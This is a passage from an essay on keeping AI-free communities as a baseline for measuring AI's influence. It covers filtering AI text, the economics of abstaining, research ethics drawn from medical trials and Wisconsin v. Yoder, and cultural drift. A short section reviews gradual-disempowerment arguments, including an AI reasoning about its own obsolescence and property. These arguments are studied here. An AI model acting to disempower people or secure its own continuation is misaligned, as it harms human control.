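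A gradient is more convincing than a single difference, but it doesn't remove self-selection, so researchers still need measurements of each group's values taken before AI.

### Keeping AI-written material out

A community or its researchers could run a library that filters out AI text. Books printed before late 2022 would be easy to select. For newer material, librarians could favour sources that contain little AI text, such as large national newspapers and university websites, and check samples with a detector. Labels on AI text would help them decide what to exclude, but offer little protection to someone who reads the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from a test on 1,601 Americans.

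Filtering out AI-written text does not remove ideas that a writer picked up from a chatbot. A stricter arrangement is to use writers, printers and teachers who avoid AI themselves. It would help to give each holdout community different suppliers, so that if one supplier's work turned out to be full of AI text, only one community would be affected, and comparing it with the others would show what had changed. If all the communities read the same newspaper, any AI influence in it would shift them all together.

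Every filter removes something besides AI. A community that reads no news written after 2022 would differ from its neighbours partly because it had missed several years of events. To control for this, researchers could give a second group the same restricted library but let its members use AI. The library could not then explain any difference between the two groups.

### How much exposure a comparison can tolerate

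Researchers may need only a known difference in exposure to AI to compare groups, even though critics can fairly object that no group is wholly free of it. Doctors can likewise learn about a drug by comparing a high dose with a low one. For an early warning, researchers may not even need to know exactly how large the difference in exposure is.

This reply fails if a little exposure produces most of the effect. If the first tenth of AI's influence moved people by 10 points and the rest had no effect, holdouts with a fifth of the exposure would have moved as far as everyone else. Velez and colleagues found that people who met the chatbot's covert argument more often were no more persuaded than those who met it less, which gives some reason to worry. Comparing groups with several levels of exposure would reveal such a pattern only if some of them had very little.

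The reply also depends on researchers keeping track of the difference in exposure. If leakage rose from 20% to 60% over several years while AI's effect on users stayed at 10 points, the observed difference between users and holdouts would fall from 8 points to 4. Researchers who had stopped measuring leakage might report that AI was losing its influence, when in fact its influence had spread to the holdouts.

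Finally, some influence reaches both groups equally, as a law does. No comparison within the country can detect it, however many people take part. Researchers could look for it by comparing similar communities in places where institutions adopted AI at different times, or by comparing both groups with survey results from before late 2022.

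## What refusing AI costs and who might pay

A community that keeps AI's influence out still has to earn a living among people who use AI. Its workers may produce less than their competitors, and customers may come to expect quotes and designs at a speed that only AI allows. If a bank or supplier replaces its telephone staff with an AI agent, anyone who refuses to talk to the agent can't query a bill or place an order. Able members can earn more elsewhere, and if they leave, everyone who stays will be poorer.

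### From Amish farms to Amish businesses

The Amish faced similar pressures long before AI. Because their families are large and many of their children stay in the community, one farm has to provide for about two households in the next generation and four or five in the one after. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) describes the result in southeastern Pennsylvania, where land is scarce. Some young people moved to less populated areas, and others took jobs or opened businesses. Moses Smucker travelled to Philadelphia six days a week in a hired vehicle to run a food stand, which had a basic website. A woodworker named John could not have a computer at home but used a computer-guided saw in his cabinet shop.

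Allen Hoover, the Mennonite who built the offline Classic Word Processor, says in The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* that his people want small firms of their own because they fear the influence of working all day in a big factory. But these firms are getting harder to run without the internet. He sells about 400 computers a year. Some communities banned them for being too similar to ordinary computers. More often, a community adopted them, grew dissatisfied when Hoover refused to add programs, built its own version and eventually moved onto the internet. He expects the Amish of Lancaster County to split over smartphones. A business tool designed for an AI-free community would probably face the same demands for more functions.

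### When able members can earn more elsewhere

Members of the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that date from 1910, traditionally shared their income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky used census records to follow 1,577 people who lived in a kibbutz in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them (22%) had left, and people with more education or more skilled jobs were more likely to leave. His paper *The Limits of Equality* found that a kibbutz's wealth helped keep people there, since members who left could take little of it with them.

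In the late 1980s many kibbutzim could not repay their debts, and living standards fell. A high-tech boom in the 1990s raised what skilled members could earn in the cities. According to The Forward's *Why the idea of an egalitarian kibbutz was always a myth*, almost all kibbutzim gave up full equal sharing to keep their most productive members, and combined market wages with a safety net. By 2004 only about 15% still shared everything. The richest were best able to do so, including Hatzerim, which made its fortune from an irrigation company. Ideology also helped, since kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing.

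An AI-free community does not have to share incomes equally, so it could pay its most able members the full value of what they produce. But if using AI raises wages outside the community, the people with the most to gain will still be tempted to leave.

### Using a product while wishing it did not exist

People may also adopt a product because life without it gets worse as others take it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They measured how much active users would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then offered to have all participating students at a university give up the app together if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. On average, users would have paid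 $24 to make this happen for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

Combining the two answers gives the cost of being left out. If giving up TikTok while others keep it is $55 worse than using it, and a world without TikTok is $24 better than using it, then being without TikTok among its users is $79 worse than being without it when nobody has it. For Instagram, the figure is $53. When asked why they stayed, users most often mentioned fear of missing out. The students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so they were not simply hostile to technology. But only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the others may feel differently.

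The pattern may extend beyond social media. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports a survey in which 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would have preferred a world without such brands.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI. Some uses of AI are probably like map apps, since a person who gets help with a recipe doesn't harm anyone else. Job applications may be more like TikTok, because an applicant who writes unaided can look worse beside those who used AI. Zhao and colleagues' payments to people who gave up AI show only how much money it takes to get someone to stop alone. People should need less to stop together. When Bursztyn and colleagues told students that the other participants would also be asked to give up the app for money, the payment they required fell by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram. This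 is a reason to support whole communities of abstainers rather than scattered individuals.

### A model of competing groups

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models how ways of using AI spread. In the model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. People either use no AI, use it for advice while doing the work themselves, or let it do most of the work. AI makes copying more accurate but makes people's results more alike, and both effects are stronger when AI does most of the work. People also tend to adopt the AI habits of more skilled people they meet.

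Let α be the typical copying error, β the spread of results and N the size of the group. The group's average skill then changes in each generation in proportion to

β × (0.577 + ln N) − α.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000. In one of the paper's examples, using AI for advice cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while letting AI do the work halves both.

| | How far the average person falls short of the best | Group's progress per generation |
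|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| AI for advice | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| AI does the work | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Letting AI do the work gives the average person the best result now, so others copy the habit, even though it halves the group's progress. It drove out the other two habits when everyone could copy everyone else. People who used AI only for advice could win if the population was divided into separate groups, because their group had time to pull ahead before the habit of letting AI do the work spread to it. They won reliably only when people learned their AI habits within their own group more than about 90% of the time.

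People who used no AI lost both to people who took its advice and to people who let it do the work. In the example, the group without AI progresses almost as fast as the advice group and twice as fast as the other, but its members keep meeting outsiders who are doing better at the moment, and copy them. Complete isolation would prevent this copying, but a small isolated group learns slowly. With 100 people instead of 1,000, progress without AI falls from 2.74 to 1.59.

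The model assumes that skill is a single number, that more skill always brings more success, and that AI's effects never change. Zhong and colleagues chose settings in which using AI only for advice was better for the group in the long run. They acknowledge that their model and the older one it extends have had little empirical testing, and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety. People in the model keep a habit only because it succeeds. The Amish have kept using horses for generations while their neighbours drive cars, so the model probably understates how long a committed group can hold out.

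### The price of keeping up

Suppose that AI users and abstainers both start on $50,000 a year. After inflation, users' incomes grow by 3% a year and abstainers' by 1%. These rates are illustrations, not forecasts. After 20 years, users earn 48% more than abstainers, since 1.03²⁰ / 1.01²⁰ = 1.48. The last column gives the payment that would close the gap for 10,000 working abstainers.

| Year | User's income | Abstainer's income | Gap per person | Payment for 10,000 people |
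|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51,500 | $50,500 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 10 | $67,200 | $55,200 | $12,000 | $120 million |
| 20 | $90,300 | $61,000 | $29,300 | $293 million |
| 30 | $121,400 | $67,400 | $54,000 | $540 million |

The payments for the first 20 years add up to about $2.7 billion. An endowment that earned 5% a year after inflation would need about $13 billion at the start to continue the payments forever. At 3% or less, no endowment would be large enough, because the payments would eventually outgrow it.

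A sponsor might not need to close the whole gap. The abstainers in this example are still 22% richer after 20 years than when they started, although housing and land may cost more as their neighbours' incomes rise. A smaller group would also cost much less. A group of only 300 people might be enough to give an early warning, and closing the gap for them in year 20 would cost less than $9 million.

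### Who could pay

A tax exemption could support people who refuse AI without an annual grant. Since 1965, American law has allowed the Amish and some other religious groups to opt out of Social Security, the national pension scheme. A self-employed member who earns $50,000 saves about $7,000 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. In return, members give up the benefits, and their community has to look after its own old and disabled people, so part of the saving must pay for care. In year 20 of the example, the exemption would save an abstainer about $8,600, compared with a gap of $29,300. The law also requires the group to have existed since 1950, which rules out any community founded to avoid AI.

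Governments also pay people to refrain from something profitable. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers a yearly rent to take sensitive land out of production for 10 to 15 years. A similar contract could pay households to avoid AI. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week, paying 10,000 people would cost about $21 million a year, though people would probably want a higher rate for a ten-year commitment than for a two-week one. Inspectors can't see private chatbot use the way they can see a ploughed field, and people who lapse would have a financial reason to hide it. Whether or not payment undermines consent, yearly payments also give the sponsor power over the group. An endowment under the community's own control would reduce that power, and the kibbutz evidence suggests that shared wealth would help keep able members.

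Labels for human-made goods let makers pass the cost of refusing AI to customers willing to pay it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began offering a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. If a competitor using AI makes 48% more goods in the same time, a maker without AI needs a price 48% higher to earn as much per hour. Some people would pay that for a handmade table, but probably few would for an invoice or a bag of flour. Buyers also have to believe the label, and AI use is hard to detect in a finished product.

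A legal right to be served without AI would keep banks, clinics and public offices open to people who avoid AI, though it would not raise their incomes. European data protection law already gives people a limited right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. That right does not extend to everyday service, and an official who reviews a case can still consult a chatbot. Serving a small minority need not cost much. If a call answered by a person costs a bank $10 more than an automated one, and 1% of callers insist on a person, the average cost of a call rises by ten cents. The cost would be much higher if many AI users also preferred to talk to a person.

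### Whether the support would last

All of these arrangements depend on outsiders who vote, pay taxes or buy furniture. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people in general could lose their influence without any sudden AI takeover. As Jedlička summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI would replace people in work and economic decisions, AI-generated content would transform culture, and governments would work efficiently without democratic participation. Abstainers would probably lose their economic bargaining power first, because their work would be the first to become uncompetitive. Cultural change could also weaken labels if customers stopped caring whether a person had made their table.

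*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that live on oil income and so need their citizens' work less. It urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent oil money on jobs and services for citizens who have little political power. An AI-free community could similarly receive a comfortable grant but have no way to defend it.

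Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would own the capital and could tax any AI wages at more than 50%. Economic power might become concentrated among fewer people, but people as a whole would not lose it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise argues that governments could tax companies run by AI and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the vote. These arguments are less reassuring for abstainers, who may own little of the AI economy and would depend on the goodwill of those who owned more.

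Ownership may not secure influence for long, either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave Rob Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats kept great estates well into the industrial age, even as they lost much of their political power.

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if people would not notice what was happening and organise against it. The Haredi campaign against AI is a small example of such resistance. Jedlička draws on social theory and history but does not estimate how strong the resistance would be.

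In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues that even people who produce nothing could keep their property if AIs owned property too. An AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete would not want to set a precedent for seizing the property of the unproductive. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted this, because AIs might stay productive through upgrades unavailable to people. If Assadi is right, a community that refuses AI would be safer with an endowment than with a yearly grant, because seizing an endowment would alarm other owners, while a legislature can end a grant without threatening anyone's property.

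## Whether it is right to keep people apart from AI

A sponsor with enough money could keep an AI-free community going and still wrong the people in it. Whether they are wronged depends largely on why they live without AI. Some people already abstain, and researchers only study them. Others abstain because a sponsor asks or pays them to. Others go without because a parent, a religious leader or a government keeps AI from them.

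### Four tests from medical trials

Medical researchers need informed consent, meaning participants understand what a trial involves and freely agree to it. Participants may withdraw at any time. Researchers assign treatments at random only under equipoise, when experts are unsure which treatment is better. They also set stopping rules in advance, so that a trial ends early if one treatment proves clearly better or does serious harm.

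| | Already abstain | Recruited by a sponsor | Kept unexposed by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Passes, if each person agrees to the study | Passes for weeks; needs renewal over years | Fails |
| Freedom to withdraw | Passes for the study itself | Passes if leaving carries no penalty | Usually fails |
| Equipoise | Not needed, as researchers assign nobody | Plausible overall, but not for every use of AI | Fails where AI would clearly help the person |
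| Stopping rule | Needed only for the study | Needed for the abstention too | Rarely exists |

In the most notorious breach of these principles, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Doctors didn't tell the men what they had and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Curing the men would have ended the study. Researchers who study a reference population face a similar temptation to keep AI from its members, because each member who takes it up makes the data less useful.

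Even people who already abstain from AI need some protection. A bishop's permission cannot replace each member's consent, and a member who admits to using AI could face punishment, so researchers must keep members' answers from the community's leaders. Researchers must also avoid influencing the decision to abstain. A sponsor who offers a district money to keep its ban on AI is recruiting people to abstain, not just studying people who already do.

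Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI for up to two weeks, and their experiment shows how recruitment can work. Participants could know what they were giving up, and nobody could be sure whether they would be better off. A ten-year contract is harder to justify because nobody in 2026 can tell recruits what they will be missing in 2036. The sponsor would have to explain every year what AI can now do and ask for consent again. This would expose recruits to some information about AI, but a person could explain it without a chatbot. Payments of any size should come weekly or monthly, because a large bonus at the end, or a house that belongs to the sponsor, would penalise anyone who left in the ninth year.

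When others keep people away from AI, those people cannot consent to it. Doing so may still be right if it serves their own interests, as when a parent keeps a toddler away from chatbots, but their usefulness to researchers is not enough to justify it. American rules generally allow no more than minimal risk to healthy children in research that offers them no benefit. They also require the parents' permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. A study that kept children from AI throughout childhood would be hard to fit within those rules.

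### When AI would clearly help

Experts may be unsure whether life without AI is better overall but sure that one use of AI saves lives. Suppose doctors find 5 cancers in every 1,000 people they screen, and 7 with the help of AI. In a group of 10,000 people who go without it, doctors would miss 20 cancers that AI would have helped them find. The group might be happier on average than its neighbours, but that would not help the 20 people whose cancers were missed.

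The community should let its doctors use such a program. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan doesn't talk to the patient, so even a rule like Ger's, against free conversation with AI, would allow it. The choice is harder when the benefit comes through conversation, as with a chatbot that answers a frightened patient's questions at night. Members should know about that benefit and decide for themselves. An independent committee should review the evidence every year and be able to lift restrictions, since researchers who want the data have a conflict of interest.

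Adults may refuse treatment for themselves, but they have less right to refuse it for their children. New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak. In 2022, the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 (Curtis, *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*, 2026). A federal appeals court rejected the schools' challenge, and the Supreme Court asked it to reconsider. The appeals court upheld the law again, Terrell reported in July (*Second Circuit Upholds New York Vaccine Mandate Against the Amish*, 2026). By October the Amish had returned to the Supreme Court (Observer Today, *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court*, 2026). Vaccines also protect other people's children, so a state has more reason to require them than to require an AI diagnosis, though missing that diagnosis could be just as harmful to a sick child.

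### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The closest legal precedent for raising children without AI is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from Amish churches kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. An expert on Amish society testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community as it then existed.

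The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It held that only interests of the highest order could outweigh a genuine claim to religious freedom. It also found that one or two more years of school would do little for children whom the Amish were already training for farm life. Chief Justice Burger wrote that isolated religious orders had preserved important Western values in the Middle Ages, and that nobody could assume today's majority was right and the Amish wrong. His reasoning comes close to the argument for keeping a reserve of values.

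But the ruling would protect few communities founded as reference populations, and a new secular one could expect little help from it. The protection covers only religious practice, and Burger wrote that Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not have qualified. Burger also distinguished the Amish, who had three centuries of history, from groups claiming to have recently discovered a better way to raise children. Parents can lose the protection if their decision endangers a child's health or safety.

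Justice White joined the majority but said the question was close. He noted that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or computer programmers, and said the case would have been very different for him if the parents had refused all schooling. By that reasoning, a childhood without AI becomes harder to defend as more jobs require people to use it.

Justice Douglas partly dissented because the Court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. Frieda Yoder had testified that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father. Nobody had asked the other two children, and Douglas thought a court should hear from them before exempting their fathers, since a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition. He pointed out that Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children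 in 1968, so asking them all would have been practical. The majority answered that the children were not parties to the case, and left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend school against the parents' wishes.

Buss (1999), in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?*, agrees that the ruling neglects children's rights but thinks Douglas's remedy would make things worse. Officials who question children about their faith intrude on beliefs that are still forming. A child may also find it hard to speak freely. Frieda, for example, gave her answer at her father's trial. An AI-free community could instead give teenagers a confidential way to contact an outside adviser when they wanted to raise the matter.

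The U.S. Supreme Court has since extended parents' rights in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Parents relied heavily on *Yoder* to challenge a school's refusal to let children skip lessons with LGBTQ-inclusive books. They won in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025). Religion News Service quotes Justice Sotomayor's objection that mere exposure to contrary beliefs does not violate anyone's religious freedom. Stolzenberg's *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* explains that insular communities disagree because they see teaching a child to choose freely among ways of life as itself the injury. After *Mahmoud*, religious parents may have a plausible claim to withdraw a child from lessons with an AI tutor, while parents with secular objections would probably have a weaker one.

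### A child's right to an open future

The best-known version of the case for children comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that adults must hold some rights in trust for a child who is too young to use them. In an example of his quoted in Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, someone who cuts off the legs of an infant who cannot yet walk already violates the child's future right to walk down the street. Parents can likewise close off a career or a religion before the child can choose it. Feinberg called these rights together the right to an open future, and wrote that education should give children "as many open opportunities as possible".

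Feinberg nevertheless accepted the *Yoder* ruling. Bandman (2001) explains in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg sided with White because missing two years of school seemed a minor loss to the child but possibly crucial to the survival of the Amish. Bandman sides with Douglas and asks how many children who leave after the eighth grade ever return to their studies. A woman named Schwartz, who grew up Amish, told Mennonite World Review that she would have become a doctor if she had been allowed to continue her education.

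In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) objects that parents cannot keep every option open. If a sect admits only people whom it baptised as infants, a father who declines to have his daughter baptised closes an option for her but does not wrong her. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Feinberg's argument does not establish which options to include. Millum concludes that a child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights already support every justified claim that people base on a right to an open future. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that Amish parents also want their children to live by values they hold of their own accord, so it is not obvious what it means to say that these children lack access to other options.

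Growing up with AI closes an option too, because a child who has always had a chatbot can never find out what they would have thought without one. A child who grows up without AI can start using it at 18 and learn the basics quickly, so in this respect a late start leaves more options open. Missed schooling is much harder to make up, so a community that wants to raise children without chatbots should give them a full education, including qualifications that outside employers accept and lessons from human teachers about what AI can do.

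### Founders and their grandchildren

The founders of an AI-free community can consent to joining it, but their descendants grow up in it. After about 60 years, nearly all the founders will have died. A high retention rate would not prove that the younger members had freely chosen to stay. Most people raised Amish join the church, but they may do so because they value the life, because they would lose their family ties if they left, or both.

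Children raised in the community should have a realistic way to leave. The community could set aside money for each child to receive at 18, whether they stay or go, and promise that those who leave can still visit. Young adults also need some experience of what they would be refusing, so they could live elsewhere and use AI for several months before deciding.

That trial would create a problem for researchers, because eventually nearly every adult in the community would have used AI. The community could probably still serve as an early warning or a reserve, but it might not work as a strict baseline. If members can make an informed choice only after trying AI, nobody can ethically maintain a strictly unexposed population across generations. Researchers would have to settle for a group with low, known exposure, or recruit new adults who had decided for themselves not to use AI.

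### Peoples whom governments leave alone

Some governments keep outsiders away from isolated peoples. Since 1987, Brazil's agency for indigenous affairs has generally avoided contact with isolated groups in the Amazon unless their survival is at risk. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have repeatedly driven off people who tried to land.

The main reason to avoid contact with isolated peoples is disease, since they have little immunity to common infections such as measles and flu. The Panará of Brazil lost most of their people within a few years of contact in 1973. Another reason is respect for what seems to be their own choice to stay isolated, which often follows earlier violence by outsiders.

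These policies have spared some groups the epidemics that commonly follow contact, but loggers, miners and missionaries still enter protected land. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that governments should make planned contact, with medical care ready, because accidental contact was likely anyway and more dangerous. Indigenous rights campaigners replied that even planned contact could be deadly and that the decision belonged to the peoples themselves. But governments cannot ask them without making contact, so outsiders decide under either policy. People who drive off a boat are refusing its crew, which does not show whether they would refuse antibiotics they may never have heard of.

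No-contact policies for isolated peoples support leaving alone anyone who clearly refuses AI, but they offer no good reason to keep capable adults ignorant of it. An adult in Ohio or New York can hear about AI and decide whether they want it, without the risk of an epidemic. Isolated peoples may be the least exposed to AI of anyone on Earth, but researchers should not use them as a reference population, because surveying them would require the contact that endangers them.

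### Communities that use AI to shut out the world

A forum essay about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 warns that separation could become permanent. It assumes that AI does what people want, that power stays widely distributed and that nobody needs to work. In this scenario, AI makes outside culture more manipulative, which gives parents good reason to shield their children, and also makes shielding them easy. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that fit a church's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If medicine also stopped people from ageing, the elders who made the rules would never have to hand control to a new generation.

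The essay argues that reflection probably won't lead such communities to open up, although some people expect it to, because many people care more about a belief central to their identity than about believing what they would if they were better informed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues more broadly that advanced AI could make it feasible to preserve detailed values, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years.

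The essay's scenario needs several uncertain assumptions to hold at once. Its homeschoolers also rely heavily on AI, and a community that refused AI would give up the tools that make the homeschoolers' isolation so complete. The danger would return if a sponsor used AI to screen books and letters at the community's border, a tempting way to keep out AI-written text. People should therefore do the screening and publish a list of what they remove. They should never block private letters to adults or information about how to leave.

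### Using people as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends. Critics could say that a reference population does this, because its members give up something useful so that others can learn about themselves. But blood donors are also a means to someone else's recovery, and few people think they are wronged, because they give blood for their own reasons. An Amish farmer who avoids chatbots to protect his church would do so even if no researcher had ever visited. Recruits who join for the money or to help also have their own reasons.

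How a sponsor treats members who change their minds would show whether it respects their reasons for abstaining from AI. If it would close the community's school as soon as members took up AI and their answers were no longer useful to it, it was treating them merely as a means. Children have not yet formed their own reasons for abstaining, so their parents' reasons cannot answer the objection that the children are being used in this way.

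Defenders of the proposal can reply that nobody properly asked the majority for consent either. People may choose to open a chatbot, but few chose to have AI summaries above their search results or AI-written articles in their local paper. Avoiding AI is also getting harder, and no independent committee can stop its spread if it goes badly. These are good reasons to protect people who want to abstain and to measure AI's effects on everyone else. They do not justify keeping anyone from AI against their will, because wronging a small group does not help the majority.

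The reply is more persuasive for young children, because they cannot give informed consent to either upbringing. Parents who give a small child a chatbot are also choosing for the child, with little evidence about the long-term effects. Parents who refuse AI should therefore not have to meet a stricter standard than parents who allow it, unless a sponsor is paying them to refuse.

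## Telling AI influence from a community's own change

Suppose a community has chosen to live without AI for twenty years, and its members now disagree with AI users about what grown children owe their parents. AI may have changed the users' views, but the community's views may also have changed in that time, perhaps because a new minister arrived or a popular teacher moved away. Even if the two groups agreed exactly at the start, the gap shows only that at least one of them has changed. Researchers therefore have to estimate drift, which is change in a group's values that AI did not cause, before they can attribute any of the gap to AI.

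### Change by chance

Some drift is pure chance. Imagine a village of 150 people, half of whom think a promise to a stranger is as binding as a promise to a friend. Each person in the next generation copies the view of one randomly chosen person from the previous generation. Nobody favors either view when copying, but the new generation will rarely split exactly 75 to 75, and the generation after that starts from whatever split resulted.

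Geneticists study the same process in genes and call it random drift. Bertram (2021), in *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila*, gives the standard formula for how much the share of a gene variant varies after t generations. Each animal carries two copies of a gene, so the formula counts 2N copies in a population of N. A person holds only one view on a question, so for views 2N becomes N. If a share p of the community holds the view at the start, then

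variance of the change in p = p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^t].

With p = 0.5, N = 150 and four generations, the variance is 0.0066, so the typical change, its square root, is about 8 percentage points. In a town of 15,000, the typical change would be less than 1 point.

Separate communities drift in different directions, so their chance changes partly cancel out when averaged. The average of 25 independent communities typically changes by 1.6 points, a fifth as much as a single community. This is the main statistical reason to prefer many small communities to a single one.

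The population size used in the formula should often be smaller than the headcount. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) shows that if everyone learns from a limited set of role models, the community drifts as fast as one containing only those role models. If 150 people take their views from ten elders, the typical change over four generations rises from 8 points to 29, and averaging 25 such communities only reduces it to about 6 points. The right number can also be larger than the headcount where people learn mainly from their near neighbours, because rare views survive in local clusters.

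The formula also assumes that people copy a view once and keep it. If adults copied one another at random every year, 25 years would count as 25 rounds, and the typical change would be 20 points. But people have reasons for their views, and those reasons may hold the views steady or push them all one way. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, warn against applying models of chance from genetics to culture unaltered. Researchers should therefore use the formula as a rough guide and rely more on how much similar communities' answers changed before AI.

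Archaeologists have used random copying as a standard of comparison. Billiard and Alvergne describe several analyses of decorated pottery made in western Germany about 7,000 years ago. One found the variety of decoration that random copying would produce. Another, using different statistics on the same pottery, did not, and a later analysis of how the decorations changed over time rejected random copying. A single survey of a community could mislead researchers in the same way, so they need a series of surveys. Even a clear departure from random copying would show only that something, not necessarily AI, had pushed people's views in one direction.

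### Forty-five years apart in Germany

Averaging removes only changes that differ between communities. If a rise in land prices shifts all 25 communities by 5 points, their average also shifts by 5 points, and adding a thousand more communities exposed to the same prices would not help. Such systematic changes can be large, as they were in Germany.

East and West Germans lived under different political and economic systems from 1945 until 1990, when the East adopted the West's. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used the division to test whether living under a system changes what people want from the state. In 1997 and 2002, a long-running household survey asked who should provide financial security for families, old people, the sick, the unemployed and those needing care. The researchers counted the people who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state", and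 classified respondents by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved.

In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to choose the state, depending on which of the five questions was asked, than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. If it kept narrowing at a constant rate, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, and the rest from young people replacing the old.

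The narrowing then slowed. In 2017, 27 years after reunification, East Germans were still about 10 points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should support the sick. On average, individuals' views had hardly converged since 2002. On two of the five questions, even young people born after reunification leaned more towards the state if they had an East German parent. So a gap between holdouts and users could outlast the difference in exposure that caused it, and its persistence would not prove that AI was still causing it.

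Chance can't explain the German gap. In a population of ten million, two generations of random copying would typically shift opinion by about 0.02 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the gap to communism, and their best evidence is that it was wider among people who had lived longer under communist rule. The gap was between 3 and 11 points among people born after 1975, and between 21 and 49 among those born by 1930.

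Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute how far the division resembles an experiment. The regions that became East and West Germany already differed on many social and economic measures before the Second World War, and the war and the occupying armies then affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they differed from those who stayed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had already addressed migration, arguing that if the gap existed only because people with fixed preferences had sorted themselves between East and West, individuals' preferences would not have converged after 1990. Their argument gives good reason to think that experience changed people's preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the 1997 gap predated communism.

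If the whole gap arose during the division, the two populations moved apart by about a third of a point a year without any influence from AI. An insulated community with its own schools and newspapers might diverge from its neighbours as quickly. The comparison group, West Germans, also became more favourable to the state on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002, so a researcher who treated them as a fixed standard would have misjudged how the East was changing.

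### What isolation may have done in Tasmania

Isolation may itself push small groups to change in similar ways. The best-known example is Tasmania, which people reached on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians then gradually lost some of their most difficult skills. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had hundreds more.

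Tasmanians' tastes may have changed as they lost skills. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish, though they readily accepted other gifts.

Henrich explains the losses with the formula for a group's progress that Zhong and colleagues later adapted to habits of AI use. Small groups do worse in it because fewer learners outdo the person they copy. With α again the typical shortfall and β the spread of results, a skill survives only when the number of learners exceeds

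e^(α/β − 0.577).

A skill with a shortfall five times the spread needs about 80 learners to survive, and one with a shortfall eight times the spread needs about 1,700. Henrich put the number of Tasmanians learning any one skill at about 800, out of a population of 4,000. With 800 learners, the easier skill would survive and the harder one would decay, which fits the finding that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

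Other archaeologists have proposed that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because they had better options in their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, where it is colder, lived on similar animals and made arrows in a 14-step process with seven tools. The Tasmanians may also never have fished, and the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that the other losses would still need explaining.

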